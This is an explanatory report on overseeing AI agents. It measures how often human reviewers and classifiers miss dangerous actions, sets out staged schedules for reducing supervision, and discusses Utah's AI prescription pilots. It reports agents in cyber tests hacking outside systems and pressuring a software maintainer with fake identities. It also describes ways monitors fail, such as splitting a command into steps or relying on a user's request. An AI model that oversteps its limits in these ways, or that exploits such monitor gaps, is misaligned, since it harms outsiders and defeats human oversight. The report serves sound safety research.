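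OpenAI had left out the safeguards it gives customers because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product could cut the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems more than 100-fold. Its automated reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. Without these safeguards, p and m were much higher during the test than they would be in use. To keep the risk per action the same, k would have had to be more than 100 times lower.

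OpenAI also had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised them that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests two days later. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

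Agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, could do damage without escaping their sandboxes. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' cyber filters switched off. The sandboxes isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But AISI had assumed that the agents would not use the internet against real people, and did not enforce that limit.

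AISI ran 122 tests of seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the tests. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes the actions in nine of those 10 tests to Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which AISI tested 43 times.

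These agents had only two of the properties in Meta's rule, so it would not have required supervision. They could read untrusted material and communicate with the outside, but had no access to AISI's sensitive systems. Because the rule is meant to protect an agent's user from prompt injection, a company needs a separate limit on what its agent can do to outsiders.

In other tests, Anthropic's limits were missing altogether. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The models were told in the test instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search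 had missed, which also came from tests with internet access.

### Supervising the tests

AISI added real-time monitoring because it had discovered the unsanctioned actions of 25 to 28 July too late. After these actions, its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI concluded that real-time monitoring of the test itself could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner.

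AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by October it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed its test design, and was able to resume most of the paused tests. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

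OpenAI has changed both how it detects problems and how it responds to alerts. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In June, the run continued even after staff had confirmed that the activity was real.

Testing a capable agent therefore requires oversight too, and a company that plans to test more so that it can supervise less should budget for it. Showing that the operations agent's failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs, and something has to watch each one. The company can reduce the danger by testing on copies of its servers that have no connection to the live ones, but it still needs a monitor and someone on call with the authority to stop the test. Any harmful action that the monitor blocks still counts as a failure of the agent. How much supervision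 a test needs depends on what the agent could do if the limits failed. An agent that can only sort support tickets needs much less than one that can find and exploit software flaws.

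## Measuring what human reviewers and automated monitors catch

A company can test its oversight much as it can test a sandbox by attempting forbidden actions. It inserts seeded failures, which are known harmful actions kept from having any real effect, among the actions that people or monitors examine, and records which ones they stop. The share that gets through estimates the miss rate m, which has so far been assumed to be 0.5 for the operations agent.

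### A test with 1,053 reviewers

In the experiment where people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They approved or refused an agent's permission prompts in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Each tester saw one seeded failure, a prompt partway through the session that showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

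The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or about 14%. Auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a classifier does most of the approving, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The sampling error on the testers' rate is about two percentage points either way.

People also got worse as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

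Anthropic's data on its customers suggest similar habits. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of an agent's actions if 0.2% were harmful. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This is more telling because it suggests that people read plans more closely than prompts, though it is not a catch rate, since users may reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger.

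### What a reviewer adds to the classifier

The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so their misses can be compared case by case. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The number of commands both blocked and the number both allowed can be found by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
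|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, both would have missed about 100 of the same ones (910 × 116 / 1,053), but both missed 110. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5.2% of those it let through. If each of the 1,053 cases counts as a separate trial, chance would produce a gap this large in only about one in 200 such studies. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, the evidence for a real overlap is weaker. Any overlap probably arises because some commands look harmless to both people and classifiers.

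Adding the classifier to human review cuts misses from 910 to 110, while adding human review to the classifier cuts them only from 116 to 110, or about 5%. The overlap between what the two catch is only part of the reason for this small gain, since even a fully independent reviewer with the same catch rate would have reduced misses only to about 100.

The cut in p needed to make up for losing human review therefore depends on which other safeguards are in place. A company needs the 14% cut to replace these reviewers only if it doesn't have the classifier. With the classifier, a cut of about 5% is enough, for instance from 0.20% to 0.19%.

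### The operations agent with measured miss rates

The table applies these miss rates to the operations agent, which proposes 20 harmful actions a month. Containment still makes four in five of the missed actions harmless.

| Oversight | m | Harmful actions missed per month | Damaging failures per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Reviewer after 50 prompts | 0.95 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Reviewer, average of all testers | 0.864 | 17.3 | 3.5 |
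| Classifier | 0.110 | 2.2 | 0.44 |
| Classifier and reviewer | 0.104 | 2.1 | 0.42 |

With the assumed m of 0.5, the company expected two damaging failures a month. If its engineer does no better than the testers, it should expect three and a half failures. An engineer who approves 10,000 actions a month is past the fiftieth prompt most of the time, so the second row may be more realistic.

Adding the engineer's review to the classifier would prevent about one damaging failure every 44 months. At 167 hours of review a month, that is roughly 7,300 hours for each failure prevented.

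The classifier also sometimes blocks legitimate actions. In an earlier test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's own employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would block about 40 of the operations agent's legitimate actions a month, although Claude usually finds another way to proceed after a block.

### How far these figures carry over

The testers had no project of their own at risk, so an engineer responsible for live servers may check more carefully than they did. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than people at work. The study does not show which effect is larger.

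Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan. The software developer Simon Willison commented on the study in August 2026. He accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but wanted more independent confirmation, and noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

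The seeded commands may have been easier for the classifier to catch than real mistakes. An agent that goes too far is usually trying to help, so its action looks like reasonable problem-solving. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what an employee asked for, and an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The same version missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

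Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier against them, and its miss rate has fallen from 12% to 7% across the shared attacks and a set that Anthropic never saw.

Anthropic examined real-use sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode.

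These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not give the flagging rates, so they don't show which mode has more serious harm overall. For example, if the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, about 6 of the flagged manual sessions and 7 of the flagged auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse. The manual sessions may also have involved riskier work, because users choose their mode and Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

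### Independent tests of the same classifier

Outside researchers have tested auto mode on harder cases and found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine work on servers and software. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves the exact target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe ones.

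Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the actions were project edits, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. In cleanup tasks, agents that lacked the expected command often edited the underlying files instead, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the unsafe actions. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did examine and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, used 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that comes with the project, such as one that deploys a website. The tool does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file that it should leave alone. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the agent. On 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark that covers leaks, deletions and weakened security, the rates were 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no checks.

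Neither pair of figures gives a miss rate, because the agent sometimes doesn't attempt the harmful action. Wu and colleagues also used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as auto mode's classifier, and the unchecked agents ran in different software. Their results are therefore better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic sells.

That design explains much of the difference between the tests. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because attackers can hide instructions in them. The dangerous commands in the 1,053-person study were recognisable from their text. But the text of a command such as "make clean" doesn't show whether it is dangerous, because a file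 in the project determines whether it deletes temporary files or the source code. Willison worried about an attack of this kind, in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to fetch files with a tool that secretly sends data to the attacker.

The user's request also affects what a monitor catches. *Ajar* (2026), another independent test, found that auto mode allowed every call it was shown when the user's own message asked for the call. Wu and colleagues' users also asked for the command that did the damage. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

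So a monitor's miss rate depends on the kind of harm. Suppose that half of the operations agent's 20 harmful actions are obvious and the classifier misses 11% of them, while the other half come from vague instructions and it misses 81% of those. It then misses 46% overall, and the company should expect about 1.8 damaging failures a month instead of 0.44. Before using the 89% catch rate, the company would have to sort its agent's past mistakes by kind.

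### Why human review degrades

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who see many prompts to stop paying attention to what they approve. Fatigue could explain why the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5% within a session. But it explains only a small part of the misses, because testers who had seen few prompts still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

Some reviews fail because the reviewer lacks information from the start. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a script by name authorises everything in it.

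Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of an agent has to supervise it while also trying to get the work done. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue and the pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

Many users respond by removing the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

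Other causes work over months or years. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can make its operators less able to supervise it. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators lose practice and lose track of what is going on, but they must still step in when something unusual happens. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. An engineer who no longer configures servers by hand gradually gets worse at spotting errors in an agent's configuration.

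Improving the agent can therefore weaken the oversight. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argues that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. In the residual-risk equation, a fall in the agent's failure rate, p, would then raise the reviewers' miss rate, m. If better testing halved the operations agent's failure rate but its reviewers' miss rate rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the expected damage would fall by only a quarter.

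Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train later models on users' approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training would reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, and the next agent would be harder to review.

The evidence for these slower effects is less direct than the evidence for fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues draw largely on research into earlier automation and other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Anthropic's study cannot test for a loss of skill, because it measured each person in a single session.

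### Designs that help reviewers

Asking for fewer approvals saves time, but it may not make people more careful with those that remain. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who do not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

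| Method | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model approves routine actions and the person decides the rest | 10 | 54% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

People who saw 10 prompts did no better than people who saw 18. Those who set rules in advance did worst, mainly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions when asked. The study took about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up, and cutting prompts might help more in a long working day. But even if breaks and fewer prompts kept the operations agent's engineer as alert as the testers were early on, damaging failures would fall only from 3.8 to 3.3 a month.

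Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers. The prompts in Yan's study described consequences in plain language, such as posting publicly that the user is travelling, and overreaching actions were common. Results still varied widely by action. Among people asked to approve every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed the public post.

Giving reviewers better evidence has a larger measured effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient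 and the tool are allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
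| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Also stating the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Stating the consequence made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display.

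Reviewers with more evidence also refused more harmless requests. At the rates in the last row, they would refuse about 1,400 of the operations agent's harmless actions each month, compared with about 830 for people who saw only a short description. In practice, they would probably refuse fewer harmless actions and miss more harmful ones, because people are worse at spotting harmful actions when these are rare.

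Evidence helps automated approvers too. Wu and colleagues built a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, then gives the approving model a short report of what changed. When it replaced auto mode's classifier, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER.

The researchers also paired each dangerous tool with a harmless version that had the same request and command. In their own agent software, an approver without the report blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, while one with the report blocked 1.0%. Seeing the effects therefore let the approver be strict while rarely blocking legitimate work. The method suits changes to files, which the system can undo, but emails and payments can't be tested this way. A malicious tool might also behave well until it detects that it has left the test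 copy.

Reviewing plans is another good use of people's attention, since users already reject many of them. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that experienced developers tend to expect an agent to follow its plan, when it may not. It makes sense for a person to judge whether the plan is what they want and for a monitor to check each command.

People could also decide cases that are hard for a monitor to classify. Anthropic's classifier has a fast first stage that flags anything suspicious and a slower second stage that rechecks those flags. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the first stage missed 6.6% of real overreaching actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage reduced the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

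At those rates, the second stage would release about 810 of the operations agent's harmless actions each month, along with about 2 of the 20 harmful ones. An engineer could review these released actions in about 14 hours instead of 167. If the engineer caught 76% of the harmful ones, as people did with the best display in the invoice study, the number missed each month would fall from 3.4 to 1.8. If the engineer caught 13.6%, it would fall only to 3.1. The person who gave the instruction is well placed to decide such cases, because the doubt is often about what they meant.

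A company can keep checking whichever design it chooses. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and treating missed ones as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest separating the reviewer from whoever benefits when the agent's work is approved. A modest number of seeded failures is enough to roughly estimate a monitor's miss rate. If it stops 89 of 100, its true miss rate is probably between 6% and 19%. Measuring what a reviewer adds takes more seeded failures, because only the 11 that the monitor missed can show whether the reviewer catches what the monitor doesn't.

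### When language models check one another

Since people add so little to a good classifier, a company might add a second AI monitor instead. The second monitor helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and recent studies suggest that different models often make the same mistakes.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to pick the better of two answers where the right choice was known. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula for correlated tests, the three together provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

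Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

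It is less clear whether buying the second model from another company helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check online shops' product descriptions, found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Among the most capable models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the correlation was about 0.4 whether or not they came from the same provider. It was 0.07 between these models and much weaker ones with publicly available weights.

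Suppose the operations agent's classifier misses 11% of harmful actions and the company adds a second monitor that can also block them.

| Second monitor | Its own miss rate | Error correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent | 11% | 0 | 1.2% |
| Equally good, similar errors | 11% | 0.56 | 6.7% |
| Weaker, different errors | 34% | 0.07 | 4.8% |

Even the monitor with similar errors cuts misses by about 40%, compared with 5% for the testers. The weaker monitor cuts them by more, but if it also misjudged a third of harmless actions, it would block more than 3,000 of them a month. The correlations come from judging answers and may not hold for dangerous commands. Measuring them with seeded failures would show whether they do.

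An agent and its monitor can also make the same errors. The version of Anthropic's classifier in the earlier tests ran on a Claude model, like the agent it was checking. If both misread which database is live, the agent will propose the deletion and the monitor will approve it. A seeded command written by a person would not reveal this weakness, so the company should also measure m on mistakes the agent has actually made.

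Monitors that do not rely on a language model's judgement may fail in different ways from those that do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tests a monitor that records where each file's contents came from and checks them against the user's restrictions, without extra calls to a language model. In 240 runs with malicious instructions, the agents carried out a forbidden action 110 times without the monitor and 13 times with it. But when some records were missing, the share of multi-step violations it detected fell from 86% to 64%.

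## Reducing supervision as evidence accumulates

Once a company has measured how often its agent fails and how many failures its reviewers miss, it can plan how to supervise the agent less. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A good record may justify moving an engineer from approver to observer, but the company still has to decide which actions this covers and how much evidence it needs.

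### A staged procedure

The company can start by deciding how many failures it would accept each month for each type of action. Suppose the operations agent's 10,000 monthly actions consist of 6,000 service restarts, 3,000 changes to backed-up settings, and 1,000 deletions or access grants.

| Type of action | Failures accepted per month | Tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed | Least supervision allowed |
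|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting a service | 60 | 1% | 299 | Sampling |
| Changing a backed-up setting | 15 | 0.5% | 598 | Sampling |
| Deleting data or granting access | – | – | No number is enough | Approval of each action |

Taneja and Weber propose similar bands for coding agents, with a tolerable rate of 10% for writing documentation, 5% for ordinary shell commands and 2% for changes to business logic. But their software uses a single threshold of ten clean approvals for all actions, which they admit is too low. It keeps a separate count for each type of action on each resource, so an agent can be free to edit documentation in one repository and still need approval to edit it in another.

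Engineers check every action of a given type before it runs, until that type reaches its threshold. They then let these actions run without prior approval and review all of them within a day, while the backups still exist. If that period also goes well, they review only a random sample, such as 10%. Skipping the middle stage is risky because that stage is the first time the agent's actions take effect without anyone filtering them. It also lets reviewers see what each action did, not only what the agent proposed.

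*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that when people stop watching each step, checking moves into permissions, checkpoints, validation and recovery. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents it examined, 40 clearly showed how the agent's use of tools was managed and 37 showed monitoring records, but only 6 showed where the checkpoints were and 2 showed how to recover from a mistake. Developers may have controls that they don't publish. Still, a company should confirm that it can undo an action before it lets an agent take that action without approval, since a checkpoint after a payment comes too late to stop it.

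### Actions that should always need approval

In Taneja and Weber's system, 13 of 33 types of action always require approval, however long the agent's clean record. These include running code from the internet, reading credentials, running destructive commands, changing access rights, deploying software and deleting repositories. Taneja and Weber's reason is that these actions cannot be undone, and a clean record does not change that.

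Continuing to require approval for these actions may take little of reviewers' time. When Taneja and Weber had an agent install 53 skills, their system stopped it 170 times, or 3.2 times per skill, and 145 of those stops were for ordinary shell commands. If those commands had no longer needed approval, the system would have stopped the agent only 0.5 times per skill. Reviewing the operations agent's deletions and grants of access would take an engineer about 17 hours a month.

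The rule works only if the system recognises the type of action. Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in ways that kept their effect, and their system missed all three cases that split a download-and-run command into separate steps. Each step looked ordinary on its own. An agent could therefore carry out an action that should never graduate to less supervision by combining several that already have.

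A permanent approval requirement is also only as reliable as the person approving the commands. If the engineer catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in the Anthropic experiment, the company would do better to remove the agent's permission to delete databases and have someone delete them by hand.

### Why approved runs overstate reliability

A record of runs under human approval measures the combined performance of the agent and the reviewer. Taneja and Weber point out this selection problem in their own method. Every run that counts towards graduation is one that a reviewer approved, but after graduation the agent runs without a reviewer. The company needs to know how often the agent will fail without review, and the record only shows how often it fails with review. Taneja and Weber know of no way to estimate the unreviewed failure rate from the approval record alone.

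If a company reduces supervision after a run of consecutive approvals, an agent qualifies sooner when its reviewers miss more failures. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of its proposed actions, and the company requires 149 consecutive approvals, a number meant to rule out a failure rate that high. If reviewers catch every failure, the agent has a 5% chance of passing on its first attempt. If they catch 40% of failures, they reject only 0.8% of its proposals, and its chance of passing rises to 30%. If they catch 13.6%, it rises to 67%.

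### Correcting the estimate with seeded failures

The remedy has two parts. The company first has to score each proposal as the agent made it, before a reviewer changes or rejects it. If an engineer corrects a wrong setting and then approves the change, the log may show a clean run, but the agent failed. The company also has to insert seeded failures, to learn what share of real failures the reviewers are likely to notice. Then

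estimated failure rate = share of proposals rejected as harmful / share of seeded failures caught

If reviewers reject 4 of 1,000 proposals and catch 40% of seeded failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.4% / 0.4 = 1%. About ten of the proposals were harmful, and reviewers missed six of them. For the operations agent's 9,000 restarts and settings changes, this means planning for 90 failures a month instead of 36.

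The estimate is rough because it is based on only four rejections. The true rejection rate could be between 0.1% and 1.0%, so the failure rate could be between about 0.3% and 2.6%, even if the 40% were exact. Someone also has to check the rejected proposals, since reviewers sometimes refuse harmless ones. If two of the four were harmless, the estimate falls to 0.5%.

The number of clean runs needs the same correction. If reviewers catch 40% of failures, the company has to exclude a rejection rate of 0.4% to exclude a failure rate of 1%. That takes 748 approvals without a rejection instead of 299. For the settings changes, the number rises from 598 to 1,497.

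This assumes that reviewers catch seeded failures as often as real ones. If the seeded failures are too obvious, the company will overestimate how many failures its reviewers catch and therefore underestimate how often its agent fails. If the reviewers had caught 40% of the seeded failures but only 10% of the real ones, the agent's true failure rate would be 4%. Copying the agent's past mistakes makes the seeded failures more realistic, though it leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed. Seeded failures should also be rare, because people look harder when they keep finding problems. At one per 100 actions, the operations agent's reviewers would see about 100 seeded failures a month.

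A separate audit can test the assumption. If the 1% estimate is right, about 6 of the 996 approved actions were harmful, and specialists who thoroughly investigate 500 of the approved actions should find about 3 harmful ones. If they find 15, the agent's failure rate is closer to 3.4%, and the reviewers caught only about 12% of its failures.

### The cost of consecutive approvals

In Taneja and Weber's system, one rejection sets the count back to zero. An agent that needs 149 approvals in a row will usually need many more in total:

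expected approvals = (1 − qᴺ) / ((1 − q) × qᴺ)

Here N is the number of consecutive approvals the agent needs, and q is the probability that a run is clean. With N = 149 and a true failure rate of 2% (q = 0.98), the expected number of runs is 965. This number depends heavily on the agent's failure rate.

| True failure rate | Expected approvals to reach 149 in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 174 |
| 1% | 347 |
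| 2% | 965 |
| 3% | 3,085 |

These figures assume that reviewers catch every failure. Taneja and Weber think several hundred approvals, spread over months, is a plausible amount of work for frequent, low-risk actions. For rarer actions, they suggest using the figures as a guide to what a company cannot responsibly automate.

The table also shows a flaw in the rule. An agent with a 3% failure rate will eventually graduate at a 2% tolerance if the company keeps restarting the count. At the operations agent's rate of about 100 settings changes a day, this would take about a month. The 95% confidence applies only to a single attempt. With three attempts, an agent that fails 2% of the time has a 14% chance of graduating. To bring that back to 5%, the company would have to require 202 consecutive approvals at each attempt and allow no more than three attempts.

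Taneja and Weber mention two less demanding rules. The company could pool evidence about one type of action across several resources, which assumes that the agent is equally reliable on all of them. Or it could replace the reset with a Beta-Binomial model, which updates an estimate of the failure rate after every run. If the company starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after 600 clean runs and one failure there is a 95% chance that the rate is below about 0.8%. The agent could then keep its freedom to restart services, where the company tolerates a 1% failure rate, but not to change settings, where it tolerates 0.5%. Taneja and Weber prefer the strict count because it keeps each resource separate and an auditor can reproduce it by counting.

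### What restores supervision

The company should decide in advance what will restore the approval requirement, because a team that has come to rely on an agent will be reluctant to restore it. One trigger is the number of failures reviewers find in a monthly sample. Suppose they check 900 of the operations agent's 9,000 graduated actions each month and catch 40% of the failures among them. At a failure rate of 0.2%, they would find fewer than one failure a month on average. A rule that restores approval after three failures in a month would then give a false alarm about once in 27 months.

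If the failure rate jumped to 1%, the rule would have a 70% chance of restoring approval in any given month. If the rate only doubled, to 0.4%, the chance would be 18%. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting large changes than small ones. Reviewing more actions or using better reviewers would help.

A serious incident, a security alert or a broken backup should each restore the approval requirement for the affected actions immediately, without waiting for a count. Taneja and Weber suggest that if a public registry flags a skill as suspicious, everything the agent does with that skill should need approval again, whatever its record.

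Supervision can also return for a single case. Utah allows an AI system to renew some psychiatric prescriptions, and TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* lists reasons the system must pass a case to a human, including signs of self-harm or mania, changes related to pregnancy, severe side effects, worsening symptoms and mismatched identities. The list protects people only from dangers that someone anticipated and that the system can recognise. Patients can also ask for human review at any time, and pharmacists can escalate cases.

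### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced another Utah pilot, in which an AI system issues initial prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician oversight. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued in a stage that covers 500 patients, and then checks a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

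ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, gives a somewhat different account. Two physicians independently approve each of the early prescriptions. In the final stage, the sample reviewed is 10% of each month's prescriptions, plus every case with an escalation or side effect. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

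If physicians noticed no errors among the first 100 patients, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 3%. If they noticed none among the first 500, it would be about 0.6%. These bounds assume that physicians notice every error. If they noticed only half, the bounds would be about 6% and 1.2%.

The 95% agreement target is much easier to meet than a requirement for an error-free record. With 100 prescriptions, it allows five disagreements, so the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 10%. The company says clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would meet the target about four times in five. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of whether a prescription is right. Two good physicians may choose different creams, and if the physicians work from the same photographs and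 questionnaire as the system, they may mistake the same rash for acne.

This schedule can detect common errors quickly. An error that affects 3% of patients has a 95% chance of appearing among the first 100. The schedule is less reliable for small groups of patients. If 2% of the first 500 patients have an unusual skin condition, that is only ten patients, and ten cases without an error rule out only error rates above 26%. Rare harm is also likely to go undetected. If one patient in 10,000 has a serious reaction, the chance of seeing a reaction among the first 500 is about 5%.

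In the last stage, the physician must rely on a sample to find errors that the earlier stages missed. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician checks 100. If 1% are wrong, there is a 63% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If 0.1% are wrong, the chance is 10%. Checking the sample weekly instead of monthly reveals errors sooner, but doesn't reveal more of them. Reviewing every side effect adds a more targeted check, but it can miss useless treatments, which may cause no side effects.

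The small number of patients is easier to defend because the system can do little damage. It can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it does not treat severe acne. The company also can't speed up the schedule on its own, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires written approval signed by all parties for any change to the safety protocol. Under its terms, the agreement is not an endorsement by the state.

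Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, collects evidence separately for each class of drug. A good record with blood-pressure drugs therefore doesn't reduce supervision for diabetes drugs. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class before the system can renew drugs in that class by itself, and about 10% of renewals after that. If all 250 are correct, the upper bound on the error rate for that class is 1.2%.

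A numerical schedule doesn't guarantee that everyone will accept the result. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in April 2026, about three months after it began. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). Nolla worked with the board before launching.

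### Removing the safety driver from self-driving cars

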